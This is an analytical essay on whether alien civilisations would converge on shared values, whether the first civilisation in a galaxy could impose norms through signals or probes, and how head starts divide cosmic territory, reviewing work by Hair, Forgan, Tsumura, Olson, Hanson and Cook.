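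If realism is true, everyone has the same truth to aim at, so people are more likely to end up with the same beliefs. But that truth has no particular connection with what they already want, so it would probably seem strange or even alien to them. If internalism is also true, they might avoid learning it, as people avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. If externalism is true, they might learn it and carry on as before.

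Superintelligent advisers would help with mistakes of fact and logic, and each person might be able to run billions of simulations of themselves thinking for millions of years. But people could still ignore the results, or tell the advisers to take a religion or an ideology for granted, much as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. And an argument that would convince someone after a million years of thought may not convince them now. Forethought compares presenting such an argument to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

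If antirealism is true, the gap between values and motives is much smaller, but people no longer share a common target. On the simplest version of antirealism, the best outcome is the one you now prefer, and people prefer different things. On a more sophisticated version, it is the one you would prefer after ideal reflection. But a single correct way to reflect would be the kind of objective standard that antirealists doubt exists. If everyone reflects in their own way, the result will depend on what the essay calls free parameters, which are choices that consistency and factual knowledge leave open.

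Even two classical utilitarians, who both think the best future has the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, would face such choices. They could still disagree about what pleasure is, which sizes and types of brain produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best among a vast range that no human has had. One might want to fill a galaxy with tiny minds in simple ecstasy, while the other might consider that galaxy mostly wasted and prefer a few gigantic minds. They could also differ in how they reflect, for instance in how much weight they give to intuitions relative to simple theories, or in how far they are willing to move from their original views.

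Even if two civilisations had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each of 20 independent questions, they would agree on all 20 only about 12 per cent of the time. This matters only if the range of goals that lead to a good outcome is as narrow as the essay assumes. If each utilitarian thought the other's galaxy was 90 per cent as good as their own, they would have little reason to fight over the difference.

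### What could pull civilisations together

The best reply to Forethought is that experience could settle questions that argument leaves open. Someone who burns a hand seems to learn that the pain is bad by feeling it, not by working it out from other beliefs. If good experiences incline whoever has them to believe that those experiences are good, all creatures with feelings share a source of evidence, however they evolved. Forethought sees some merit in this idea but does not think anyone should be confident in it. If the utilitarians could alter their own minds, they could try both kinds of experience and compare them, which might even settle their dispute.

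Street gives a reason to doubt that pain is bad independently of anyone's attitudes. After certain drugs or operations, some patients say they feel the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. She suggests that a sensation counts as pain only if the creature feeling it is inclined to make it stop, so its badness depends partly on that inclination. This is a bigger problem for realists than for convergence. If her definition is right, every species that can feel pain shares a dislike of its own pain, whether or not there are any independent moral truths. However, none of them would have to care about another's pain.

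The failure of human philosophers to agree is weak evidence that reflection would not bring different goals together. Forethought quotes Bostrom comparing the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can barely do philosophy at all. If he is right, we can infer little from their disagreements about what much better thinkers would conclude.

Wealth might help with motivation. Suppose that a civilisation has R units of resources, spends x on itself and the rest on doing good, and values the result at

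a ln x + b(R − x).

The logarithm means that each extra unit a civilisation spends on itself adds less than the one before, while each unit spent on doing good adds the same small amount, b. Its best choice is to spend x = a/b on itself, however large R becomes. If a/b were one galaxy, a civilisation with a million galaxies would keep one for itself and devote the other 999,999 to doing good. Even a very weak desire to do what is right would then be enough to direct almost all of its resources.

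Forethought accepts that very rich agents would spend most of their resources on whichever desires are slowest to be satisfied, but those desires need not be moral. Someone might want ever more blissful copies of themselves, or want to collect galaxies for their own sake. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, around 6 per cent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return.

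Experience would also not lead every civilisation towards the same goals. A machine that calculates pi and feels nothing could not try out any experiences. Other species might be unable to have the best experiences without becoming something else, just as a bat could not find out what it is like to be human and still be a bat.

Many people expect that humans would come to agree with one another but not with aliens or machines. Forethought thinks its arguments make this less plausible. It argues that human nature is too vague to lead everyone to the same narrow target, so anything that did would have to be a feature of the arguments or experiences themselves, and could lead aliens there too. Forethought therefore expects either broad convergence across different kinds of being or almost none. It recommends acting mainly as if broad convergence were true, partly because our actions could achieve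 more in that case, though this doesn't make broad convergence more likely. If the target were wider, human nature might be enough to lead humans to it.

### Six possible outcomes

Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* (2014) lists six possibilities, ranging from near-universal agreement to no standards at all, and does not choose between them. He leaves out agreement reached by bargaining because his list is about what agents should value in the first place. The last column of the table applies his alternatives to the question of who leads.

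| What is true about values | Where reflection leads | Does it matter which civilisation leads? |
|---|---|---|
| There are facts about what everyone should value, and advanced species tend to discover and adopt them. | Most intelligent beings have similar preferences. | Very little, unless the leader is one of the rare exceptions. |
| There are such facts, but they move only part of each mind. | Most beings share moral values and also have values of their own. | Partly. The leader's own values decide whatever the shared ones leave open. |
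| There are no such facts, but there is a correct way to turn emotions and drives into consistent preferences. | Each being can reach the preferences that are right for it. | Yes, to the extent that their original drives differ. |
| There is no correct way, but each person's reflection settles on a stable result. | Each person has their own real values. | Yes, and it also matters who is in charge within the leading civilisation. |
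| Reflection does not settle on a stable result. | The outcome depends on accidents. | Yes, and it also matters when and how the leader does its thinking. |
| There are no facts about what is rational either. | There is no agreed standard even for making decisions. | Yes, and the leader's way of making decisions matters as well as its goals. |

Under the second alternative, how much it matters who leads depends on the share of each civilisation's resources that moral values control. If the share were 99 per cent, it would hardly matter who led, but if it were 1 per cent, it would matter almost as much as if there were no moral facts. Wei Dai calls this alternative externalist. One reader of his post objected that it is a weaker form of internalism, because the moral part of each mind finds the facts motivating.

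Under the third and fourth alternatives, two species with very similar drives could still end up with similar goals. Wei Dai places the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky near these alternatives. According to Wei Dai, Yudkowsky believes that there are moral facts about what every intelligence should value, but that only humans are likely to discover them and be moved by them. Wei Dai finds this a strange use of "moral facts", and would keep the phrase for facts that most intelligent beings could discover and find at least somewhat motivating. Forethought's argument about narrow targets is a reason not to expect all humans to agree this closely.

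If reflection never settles, even two identical copies of one civilisation could end up with different goals and become rivals. Wei Dai suggests that the result could depend on the order in which someone encounters philosophical arguments, or on whether they drank a cup of coffee before starting. Knowing which species led would then not be enough to predict what it would do.

Under the third and later alternatives, there are no facts about what everyone should value, so no leader would be better than another by a neutral standard. Which one led would still matter to the civilisations themselves.

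Even under the first alternative, the leader has to finish thinking before it makes irreversible decisions. Suppose every civilisation would reach the same values after a million years of reflection, but the first one launches its probes after a thousand. It could use up stars, or fix its goals permanently, in pursuit of something it would later have rejected. Civilisations that started later and thought for longer would have better values but fewer resources left to act on them.

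## Whether the first civilisation in a galaxy could set the norms for the rest

Civilisations that would never arrive at the same values independently could still share them if they all learned from the same teacher. The first civilisation in a galaxy is the obvious candidate, because it could broadcast for a very long time before any other had a radio telescope. Younger civilisations that received those broadcasts as soon as they began listening might adopt the rules in them before working out their own, which would give the first civilisation hegemony over the others.

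### A long time alone

In *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence*, Hair (2011) explored the idea that all civilisations follow the lead of one especially distinguished civilisation. He randomly drew each simulated civilisation's arrival time, the date when it can first receive interstellar messages, from a bell curve. Most dates fall near the middle of the curve and the earliest falls in the thin tail, so the gap between the first and second civilisations is usually much longer than the gaps that follow.

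Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, reports that the first civilisation in Hair's simulation could be alone for up to 300 million years. Forgan repeated the simulation with 10,000 runs instead of Hair's 100, and the longest gap he found between the first and second civilisations was about 2 billion years. Light crosses the disc of the Milky Way in roughly 100,000 years, so a signal could cross it 3,000 times in 300 million years.

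Nobody knows whether arrival times follow a bell curve, since the only known date is our own. In *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, Crawford (2026) gives a separate reason to expect large head starts. The average rocky planet in the galaxy is about 7 billion years old. If technology usually takes as long to appear as it did on Earth, other civilisations would on average be 2.5 billion years ahead of us. This argument assumes life is common, which Crawford doubts.

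### Why the zoo hypothesis needs a common rule

Much of the interest in a dominant first civilisation comes from attempts to explain why we have not heard from aliens. In 1973 John Ball suggested what became known as the zoo hypothesis, that intelligent aliens may be almost everywhere but "have set us aside as part of a wilderness area or zoo". Centauri Dreams' *Life Elsewhere?* (2024) traces the basic idea to Olaf Stapledon's 1937 novel *Star Maker*.

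The zoo hypothesis, that other civilisations deliberately avoid contacting us, fails if even one of them breaks the silence, because a single message or spacecraft would reveal that we are not alone. Suppose that 10,000 civilisations could contact the Earth, and that each independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of never doing so. The chance that all of them stay silent is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. So the hypothesis requires every civilisation within reach to want the same thing, or at least to obey the same rule.

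Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024), in *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations down to the zoo*, argued that there may be only two explanations for the silence: either the zoo hypothesis is true, or technological civilisations have always been very rare. According to Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024), they answered the problem of motives with Ronald Bracewell's idea of a "pre-emptive civilization" that arose early and enforced its rules on all the others. The 10,000 choices would then no longer be independent. By 2026 Crawford was more doubtful. He saw no reason to assume that many civilisations would all follow the same rules for the zoo, and called this assumption the "monocultural fallacy", a term from Wright and colleagues.

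### Forgan's hegemony parameter

Forgan objected that Hair had considered when civilisations arise but not where. However early the first civilisation starts, it can't influence another before its signals get there. To put time and distance on the same footing, Forgan defined a hegemony parameter for each pair of successive civilisations:

H = c²T² − d²

Here c is the speed of light, T is the time between the two arrivals, and d is the distance between the two civilisations. If H is positive, the older civilisation's signal can reach the younger one before it can understand the signal. If H is zero, the signal arrives just as the younger civilisation becomes able to understand it. If H is negative, the younger civilisation matures before the signal arrives and has a chance to develop its own customs.

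If two civilisations are 10 kiloparsecs (about 32,600 light years) apart, the older one needs a lead of at least 32,600 years for its signal to arrive first. It needs a lead of 326,000 years for a spacecraft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light to arrive first. Forgan allowed for this case by replacing c in the formula with the speed of the craft.

The size of H is harder to interpret than its sign. If the lead in this example were 100,000 years, the signal would arrive 67,400 years before the younger civilisation could read it, which is the lead minus the travel time. Forgan estimates this period of early influence by dividing the square root of H by c, which gives about 94,500 years and is too long.

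### How often the chain of culture would break

Forgan tested whether influence could pass down a "chain of culture", with each civilisation teaching the next one to arise. He ran a toy model 10,000 times for each of five settings. The model had between 100 and 10,000 civilisations, scattered at random around a thin ring 7 to 9 kiloparsecs from the centre of the galaxy. Their arrival times came from Hair's bell curves and did not depend on their locations.

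He then used a more detailed model that generated stars with realistic masses, ages and chemical compositions, gave some of them planets, and let life develop at random on the suitable ones. He ran it 30 times with strict conditions for complex life, which produced a sparse galaxy, and 30 times with looser conditions, which produced a crowded one.

In the toy model, H swung between positive and negative and averaged about zero. The chain broke at least once in all 30 runs of the sparse galaxy, and in the crowded galaxy H was negative for most pairs. Forgan concluded that no single culture was likely to dominate a whole galaxy, and that several partial hegemonies were more plausible.

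His toy settings don't seem to produce so many breaks. Light takes at most 59,000 years to get from one side of the ring to the other. With 100 civilisations, they arrive about 38 million years apart even at the busiest time, so the signal would nearly always arrive before the next civilisation did. With 10,000 civilisations and the same bell curve, the gap shrinks to about 380,000 years, and roughly one link in twelve would break.

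The values of H also look too small. Forgan measures distance in kiloparsecs, and in those units a gap of only a million years between two civilisations in the same galaxy makes H more than 90,000. Yet he reports values of about 2,000 for early civilisations in the sparse galaxy, where gaps can reach 300 million years. A mistake in converting units would explain this. A crowded galaxy would still have some broken links, but his results don't reliably show how many.

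A broken link also matters less if an earlier civilisation can influence those on both sides of it. The 5,000th and 5,001st civilisations might mature too close together in time for one to influence the other, but both could have been receiving the first civilisation's signals for ages. Forgan accepts that a very long-lived civilisation could repair the chain in this way. He thinks it unlikely that one would arise early enough, but admits that we know nothing definite about how long civilisations last.

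### One club or several cliques

In his next study, *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, Forgan (2016) considered groups of civilisations instead of a chain. He asked how often all the civilisations in a galaxy would belong to a single "Galactic Club" with common norms, and how often they would form separate "Galactic Cliques".

He placed the civilisations in a habitable ring 6 to 10 kiloparsecs from the galactic centre and 2 kiloparsecs thick, with more of them towards the inner edge. Each had a random arrival time and, unlike in the toy model, a random lifetime. He sorted them by arrival time, and the first one led a group. A later civilisation joined if the leader's signal could reach it before it matured and the two could communicate before either died out. The earliest civilisation left over led a second group, and so on until every civilisation had a group. He ran the simulation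 30 times for each combination of settings.

When civilisations lasted about 100,000 years, the number of groups depended heavily on how closely their arrival times clustered. With a standard deviation of 1 million years, more than 1,000 civilisations formed about three overlapping groups spread across the whole ring. With a standard deviation of 100 million years, each civilisation formed its own group unless there were more than about 300 of them.

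Forgan then fixed the number of civilisations at 500 and varied how long they lasted. For a single club to form, the average lifetime had to exceed about 250,000 years, though one formed more easily when arrival times were tightly clustered. The paper is inconsistent about this threshold, giving it as much longer than a million years in the conclusion and several million in the abstract. Even the lowest figure exceeds the age of the oldest known fossils of our species, which Forgan puts at about 190,000 years. But he counts a civilisation's lifetime only from when it can communicate, and people have had radio for little more than a century.

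He also tried to model a galaxy in which one exceptionally long-lived civilisation appeared early on, and still got a fairly large number of groups. He concluded that a single ancient civilisation could not unite the galaxy, because groups could form too far away from it.

Distance alone cannot explain this result. The ring is 20 kiloparsecs (about 65,000 light years) across, so an ancient civilisation that kept broadcasting would reach every part of it within about 65,000 years. Only civilisations that matured during that period could escape its early influence. If the arrival times of 500 civilisations were drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of a million years or more, usually none would mature in that period.

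Forgan's test setup probably produced the extra groups. He gave all the civilisations a short average lifetime with a large spread, so a few would last very long, but the first would not necessarily be one of them. If it died early, a later civilisation would have to start a new group. The result therefore applies to a galaxy with a few long-lived civilisations scattered through its history. It does not show that an early civilisation would fail to set the norms if it lasted.

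### Why Hair and Forgan disagree about timing

Hair's argument is stronger when arrival times are widely spread, because the first civilisation then has more time alone. Forgan found that a wide spread makes a single club less likely. Hair and Forgan reach opposite conclusions because they treat survival differently. A long lead helps the first civilisation only if it lasts, or at least its signals do, until the others arrive.

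Suppose that a civilisation broadcasts for L years. Its signals will be passing a newcomer at the moment the newcomer starts listening if

d/c < T < d/c + L.

If two civilisations are 32,600 light years apart and the first sends signals for 100,000 years, the second must mature between 32,600 and 132,600 years after the first for signals to be arriving when it does. If it matures sooner, the first signal has not yet reached it, and if it matures later, the last has already passed. The 300-million-year gap that looks promising in Hair's model would be more than two thousand times too long. Forgan's requirement that both civilisations be alive to communicate is even stricter.

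The clustering result follows from the same arithmetic. If 500 civilisations each last 100,000 years and their arrival times have a standard deviation of 1 million years, about 20 exist at once at the busiest time. If the standard deviation is 100 million years, that average falls to 0.2, so most would never overlap with another.

Hair and Forgan are each right given how long they assume the first civilisation lasts. A long lead strengthens its influence if it survives for hundreds of millions of years, as Hair assumes, but if it survives for only 100,000 years, as Forgan assumes, the others must arrive soon for it to influence them. Forgan thinks such close timing is unlikely, because it would take something like a galaxy-wide catastrophe to synchronise life on distant planets. Gamma-ray bursts, the usual suggestion, affect planets only within a few kiloparsecs.

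### Messages that outlive their senders

A first civilisation might still set the norms after it died if others repeated its message. Forgan's grouping method leaves this out because it tests each newcomer only against the leader. If the leader died after teaching 50 others, a newcomer that heard from all 50 would still count as the start of a separate group.

In *The contact frontier in Galactic civilization networks* (2026), Kohji Tsumura models civilisations that exist at the same time and treats two as in contact if they are closer than the distance light travels in one civilisation's lifetime. A network large enough to span a region forms only where each civilisation has about 4.5 others within that distance. Stars are denser towards the centre of the galaxy, so civilisations there could form a network while those further out remained isolated. In his reference case, with 91 civilisations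 each lasting 6,100 years, the connected region ends about 4.3 kiloparsecs from the centre, roughly half as far out as the Sun.

Tsumura (2026), in *Spacetime contactability in Galactic civilization networks*, modelled civilisations that arise at different times and pass messages on. Spreading the civilisations out in time made large networks much easier to form, because each one's signals could reach newcomers as well as those already listening. Passing messages on requires roughly 10 per cent more civilisations than only hearing them. Chains of messages could span the galaxy once each civilisation had, on average, between about 1.1 and 1.5 active civilisations within detection range. These figures apply when the detection range is no longer than the distance light travels in a civilisation's lifetime.

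Chains like these can continue for a very long time even though every civilisation in them is short-lived. A civilisation that receives the message late in its life has little time left to repeat it. But one that starts listening when the message is already passing has its whole lifetime to send it on, so these newcomers make up for the time the message spends travelling.

Tsumura's simulation is the strongest support among recent simulations for the idea that an early civilisation could reach a whole galaxy, but it depends on every civilisation that receives the message repeating it. Tsumura estimates that if only a fraction p did so, the number of neighbours each civilisation needs would rise roughly in proportion to 1/p, to between about 2.3 and 3 if half of them refused. A message about norms might spread less well than a neutral one, because civilisations that disliked the rules would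 have a reason to stay silent or to send out different ones.

Even in a connected galaxy, some civilisations would hear nobody at first. If active civilisations are scattered at random, with an average of η within detection range, the probability that a newcomer initially hears none of them is e^(−η). For η = 1.5, this means 22 per cent of civilisations could form their own customs before they received the common message.

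In *Monte Carlo estimation of the probability of causal contacts between communicating civilisations*, Lares, Funes and Gramajo (2020) also found that timing and survival strongly affect the chance of contact. In their simulations, longer lifetimes raised that chance more than larger numbers of civilisations did. Contact was most likely when a civilisation acquired the necessary technology, since signals might already have been passing its planet. This helps Hair's argument, because the civilisation may have few settled customs about aliens at that point.

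An example shows how narrow Forgan's measure, H, is. Two civilisations 100 light years apart each last 50 years. The first arises in year 0, and the second arises and starts listening in year 80. The second receives the first one's signals from year 100 until it dies in year 130. H is negative because the second civilisation matured 20 years before the signals arrived, so Forgan would not count the two as culturally connected. Yet the second could learn from 30 years of signals and even change its norms.

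### Hearing a rule and obeying it

All these simulations model whether a signal could arrive, but not whether the younger civilisation would understand it, agree with it or care. That civilisation might adopt the sender's rules, ignore them or rebel against them. If told to leave young planets alone, it might also suspect that the sender wanted the planets for itself.

The sender could seldom check whether other civilisations followed its norms. In Tsumura's model, if civilisations can detect signals from about twice as far away as light travels in one civilisation's lifetime, a detected sender has only a 9 per cent chance of still being active. A sender that was no longer active could still set an example for a younger civilisation, but it could not answer questions or punish disobedience.

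The zoo hypothesis has a further problem because the keepers of a zoo deliberately send nothing, even if Forgan's H shows that the older civilisation could have sent a signal in time. Humans have been listening for decades without detecting anyone, and meanwhile we have been forming our own views about how to treat other species. If a zoo exists, its keepers could not have relied on the kind of early influence that Hair and Forgan discuss, so they would have to teach us the rules later or force us to follow them.

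Imposing norms by force would require ships or machines on the spot. Forgan judged it essentially impossible for the first civilisation in his sparse galaxy to be physically present in time, but he was considering craft that travel at a hundred-thousandth of the speed of light. At that speed, crossing the ring in his toy model would take almost 6 billion years. At a tenth of the speed of light, it would take less than 600,000 years, a small part of a 300-million-year lead. If craft that fast are possible, a first civilisation could station machines near every promising planet long before anyone evolved there. Bracewell's pre-emptive civilisation is much more plausible with machines on the spot than as a distant broadcaster.

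In *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model*, a 2024 simulation, civilisations filled the galaxy only if each inhabited planet founded more than three colonies before it stopped trying. Below that number, they died out or settled only a small part of the galaxy. In one run, a small civilisation survived beside a dominant one because the planets at the edge of the dominant one's territory had used up their attempts to colonise, had no suitable neighbours, or kept losing their new settlements. The study presents this as support for the zoo hypothesis. But the small civilisation survived because the dominant one had stopped expanding, so the result is weak evidence that civilisations would agree on a rule to protect smaller ones.

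Groups that start out separate could also merge or break up. Forgan notes that stars move, so neighbouring cliques would gradually mix, and that a clique's norms could change as new members joined. Two cliques might agree to differ, negotiate common rules, or fight until one imposed its own. His figures therefore describe only the first stage of a galaxy's history. He thinks that if all the civilisations in a galaxy came to enforce a zoo, the most likely reason would be that some had imposed it on the others by political or military means.

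## How a head start becomes territory

If the first civilisation in a galaxy stationed machines around every promising planet long before anyone evolved there, it would control those planets and have the means to enforce its rules. How much territory it could take this way depends on how far its machines travel before the next civilisation sets out. Olson's model of two equally fast civilisations, in which the first to reach a place owns it, shows how much territory a head start gains before anyone uses force.

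### Where the border falls

Suppose that the two homes are a co-moving distance 2C apart, and that the first civilisation has already settled a sphere of radius 2A when the second sets out. From then on, both frontiers advance at the same rate. They reach a point at the same moment if it is exactly 2A further from the first home than from the second. All the points that meet this condition lie on a hyperboloid, the surface you get by spinning a hyperbola around the line that joins the two homes:

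x²/A² − (y² + z²)/(C² − A²) = 1

Here x is the position along that line, measured from the midpoint towards the second home, and y and z are the positions in the two directions at right angles to it. The border is only the half of the surface where x is positive. If neither side has a lead, A is zero and the border is a plane halfway between the homes. As the lead grows, the border moves towards the second home and curves around it like a bowl. At its nearest point, the border is a distance C − A from the second home.

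The accelerating expansion of space eventually stops both civilisations. Let r₁ and r₂ be the co-moving distances that the first and second could finally reach if they had no rival. Their final volumes, V₁ and V₂, are then

V₁ = π(C + A) [2r₁³ + 3r₁²(C − A) − (C + A)²(C − A)] / 3C

V₂ = π(C − A) [2r₂³ + 3r₂²(C + A) − (C − A)²(C + A)] / 3C

These formulas apply only if the first civilisation has not already overrun the second's home, and only if the two domains eventually meet, which requires 2C to be no more than r₁ + r₂. If the homes are further apart than that, each civilisation gets a complete sphere.

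When both civilisations can reach much further than the distance between their homes, the latecomer's share of the joint territory is roughly (1 − A/C)/2, where A is the distance the first civilisation covered during its head start and C is the distance between the homes. The latecomer gets about a quarter of the territory if the first civilisation covered half that distance during its head start, and nothing if it covered all of it.

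### Why faster ships can hurt the latecomer

Olson was mainly interested in what it would mean for humanity to see another civilisation beginning to expand. In his main example, the other civilisation is 3 billion light years away, and we first see its activity just as we launch our own probes. The light has taken about 2.7 billion years to reach us, and the other civilisation has been expanding all that time.

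If the rival travels at a fraction v of the speed of light, its frontier has covered a fraction v of the distance that the light has covered, so A/C is v. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, the frontier is already nine-tenths of the way here when we first notice it. The table gives the results of putting Olson's values into his formulas. Volumes are in cubic billions of light years, and the last column compares the latecomer's volume with what it would have had alone.

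| Speed of both (fraction of light speed) | Latecomer's share of the joint territory | Latecomer's volume | Compared with having no rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 29% | 290 | 55% |
| 0.6 | 16% | 1,150 | 27% |
| 0.75 | 10% | 1,350 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 910 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 0.4% | 120 | 0.6% |

The latecomer's share falls steadily as the speed v rises, but its volume grows at first and then shrinks. Faster ships let it reach more of the universe before the expansion of space stops it, and this potential volume is proportional to v³. But they also bring the rival closer before the latecomer starts, and the part of the sky still open to the latecomer shrinks in proportion to 1 − v. The product v³(1 − v) is largest when v is 0.75, close to the best speed that Olson found, so the latecomer would end up with less volume if physics allowed much faster travel.

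A rival's distance has little effect on how much space it would leave us. Over a wide range of speeds, the volume left to us would differ by less than a factor of two between a rival just outside our supercluster and one 8 billion light years away, which Olson considers about the furthest plausible distance. A more distant rival has further to come, but its light takes longer to reach us, so it has been travelling for longer when we see it.

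Two visible rivals can also trap a latecomer, so it runs into a rival's border in every direction before the expansion of space stops it. If both rivals are 3 billion light years away and 90 degrees apart in the sky, this happens at speeds above about 0.76 of the speed of light. If they are on opposite sides of the sky, the threshold is only 0.29 of the speed of light, according to Olson's formula.

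All these figures are optimistic for the latecomer. Olson assumed the latecomer sees its rivals at the start of their expansion and that no others are on their way unseen. If it saw a rival that had already settled thousands of galaxies, it would have less time and less space left.

### How long a lead has to be

A lead of a million years could decide who owns a galaxy, but it would hardly affect who owns the universe. The next table applies the same formulas to two civilisations that travel at half the speed of light, with the second setting out today. The volume formulas are meant for distances between galaxies, but they aren't needed for the first row, because there the first civilisation reaches the second one's home before the second can set out.

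| Distance between homes (light years) | Head start (years) | Distance covered during it (light years) | Latecomer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 million | 500,000 | Nothing |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 500,000 | 49.97% |
| 1 billion | 300 million | 150 million | 42% |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 520 million | 22% |
| 1 billion | 2 billion | More than 1 billion | Nothing |

The third row uses the 300-million-year gap from Hair's simulation. That head start would be ample inside one galaxy, but it moves the border with a rival a billion light years away by only 75 million light years.

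Speed matters inside a galaxy too. If the first civilisation has a million-year head start on a second one 30,000 light years away, its frontier has to average more than 3 per cent of the speed of light to overrun the second's home in time. That average includes time spent building new ships at each stop. At 1 per cent, the frontier would have covered only a third of the distance when the second civilisation set out.

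The results also depend on both sides having equally fast ships. Suppose a civilisation with a billion-year lead travels at half the speed of light, and its rival a billion light years away travels at 60% of the speed of light. The faster latecomer would be first to reach any place that is equally far from both homes and more than about 3 billion light years away. It could also eventually reach 10 billion light years from home, compared with 8.9 billion for the older civilisation. A head start is therefore most secure once both civilisations have reached technological maturity and can no longer improve their ships.

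### A universe with many expanding civilisations

Olson considers only two civilisations, or at most three. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, simulated a universe in which expanding civilisations keep appearing at random until they have taken all the space. They call these civilisations "grabby" and define them as all expanding at the same speed, visibly changing the regions they control, and lasting until another grabby civilisation displaces them.

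The model was meant to explain why humanity seems to have appeared so early. About 95 per cent of stars will last longer than the Sun, some of them roughly two thousand times as long. If planets around these stars can support advanced life, most of its chances to evolve are still to come. Expanding civilisations would explain our early arrival. Once they have filled the universe, no species can evolve in an empty region, so any species that does must appear early.

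The model has three parameters. The chance that an expanding civilisation has started in a given small region by time t after the Big Bang is (t/k)ⁿ, unless another civilisation has already taken the region. The power n determines how steeply this chance rises with time, k sets the timescale, and s is the speed of expansion.

Hanson and colleagues estimate n from the history of life on Earth. They assume that evolution had to pass several "hard steps", each of which would take much longer, on average, than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n steps within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance of completing them.

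On the rare planets where all n steps succeed in time, each step takes T/(n + 1) on average, and the time left over at the end averages the same. The Earth will be habitable for complex life for about 5.4 billion years in total. About 1.1 billion of those years remain, which suggests about four steps. Life first appeared after about 0.4 billion years, which suggests about 12. Hanson and colleagues chose 6 as their middle estimate of n, after allowing for the difference between single planets and larger regions, and treated 3 to 12 as plausible.

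"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Quietness" uses today's date to estimate k, the constant that sets how often expanding civilisations appear. Humanity has some chance of founding such a civilisation within the next 10 million years or so, and the paper finds no reason to think that we would be an unusual founder. It therefore treats the present, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, as a random draw from the dates at which such civilisations begin.

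Hanson and colleagues estimate s, the speed at which civilisations expand, from the fact that we see none in our sky. In their model, expanding civilisations already control between a third and a half of the universe when a typical new one starts. If they expanded slowly, some of their domains would cover large areas of our sky. Few observers would see a fast-expanding civilisation before it reached them, because it would arrive soon after its light. Ignoring the expansion of space, ships from a billion light years away would arrive a billion years after the light if they travelled at half its speed, but only 10 million years after it at 99 per cent. Speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit our empty sky badly, and Hanson and colleagues conclude that the true speed is more than half the speed of light.

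With these estimates, expanding civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. The range of meeting times is wide partly because the parameters are uncertain. The middle half of the simulated waiting times runs from about 0.5 to 2.2 billion years if civilisations expand at half the speed of light and n = 6, and from about 0.2 to 0.9 billion years if they expand at three-quarters of the speed of light and n = 12.

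### One owner for a galaxy, many for the universe

If Hanson and colleagues are right, no single civilisation will own even the part of the universe that we could reach. That part contains about 20 billion galaxies by Ord's estimate, and nearly twice as many at the density Hanson and colleagues use. Either way, between several hundred and several hundred thousand civilisations would divide it, and even a large domain would hold less than one per cent of it.

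The earliest civilisations in the simulation tend to have the largest domains, while later ones fill the gaps between them. But neighbours eventually stop even the earliest from expanding, because no civilisation has a long enough lead over all the others in such a large volume.

Within a single galaxy, by contrast, the first civilisation to expand would probably take control without having to compete. In the model, expanding civilisations arise in roughly one galaxy in a million, and each takes over its home galaxy long before its nearest rival can arrive. Even civilisations that never expand would be scarce. At the middle estimate of n, more than 10,000 of them would have to arise for every expanding one before we should expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy.

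The estimates of domain size assume that civilisations stop when they meet and keep what they have. The model doesn't require this, and Hanson and colleagues allow that neighbours might fight instead. If some conquered others, fewer civilisations would eventually hold territory.

A simpler model suggests that the universe could fill up without any particular theory of evolution. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, dropped both the hard steps, which he notes other researchers have forcefully challenged, and the assumption that occupied galaxies look different. Each galaxy has a constant chance per year of launching a wave of self-spreading machines, which travel at a fixed speed. If X is the average number of waves that would have reached a galaxy by now, counting any it launched itself, the fraction of galaxies already taken is

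f = 1 − e^(−X).

In Kipping's model, waves of colonisation begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, about as long as Earth took to produce a technological species. Waves travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would have taken half the universe by today if about one galaxy in a million had launched one. Close to the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough.

Faster travel therefore reduces the number of civilisations needed to fill the universe. At the galaxy density Kipping uses, our event horizon encloses about 5 billion galaxies. One launch per billion galaxies would give that volume about five owners, far fewer than Hanson and colleagues predict but still more than one. If launches were much rarer than that, most civilisations would own everything they could reach because they never met a rival, rather than because they got there first.

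### Humanity's date as evidence

The number of owners in Hanson's model depends heavily on using today's date as a sample. This seems odd, since humanity has not founded an expanding civilisation and may never do so. Hanson and colleagues reply that a person on a strange planet could estimate its gravity from how high they feel able to jump, even if they never jump. In the same way, they argue, the date at which we could found such a civilisation is evidence of when others do.

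This answers the objection that the event is hypothetical, but one date is still very little evidence. Hanson and colleagues allow for this by treating humanity as equally likely to hold any place in the order of starting dates. They calculate that the date then gives the rate at which civilisations appear, accurate to within about a factor of two. The estimate is that precise only if the curve has the right shape and there are other expanding civilisations for humanity to be typical of.

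Tristan Cook rebuilt and extended the model in 2022 and found that the answer depends on how we should reason from our own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, we should favour theories on which more observers like us exist, and Cook found that this makes it almost certain that other expanding civilisations will appear in the region we could affect. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. When Cook applied this only to observers in civilisations that have not yet expanded, he became about 85 per cent confident that no other expanding civilisations would appear in that region, in which case a civilisation from Earth could own all of it.

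Cook counted this as a failure to replicate the original result, because Hanson and colleagues had implicitly relied on self-sampling. Hanson replied in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, on Overcoming Bias, that Cook's starting assumptions had largely determined the result. They favoured few hard steps and planets that stay habitable for only about 10 billion years, whereas Hanson puts the median lifetime of planets at about 5,000 billion years. If advanced life is easy to evolve, or can evolve only on short-lived planets, humanity isn't early, and no deadline is needed to explain when it appeared.

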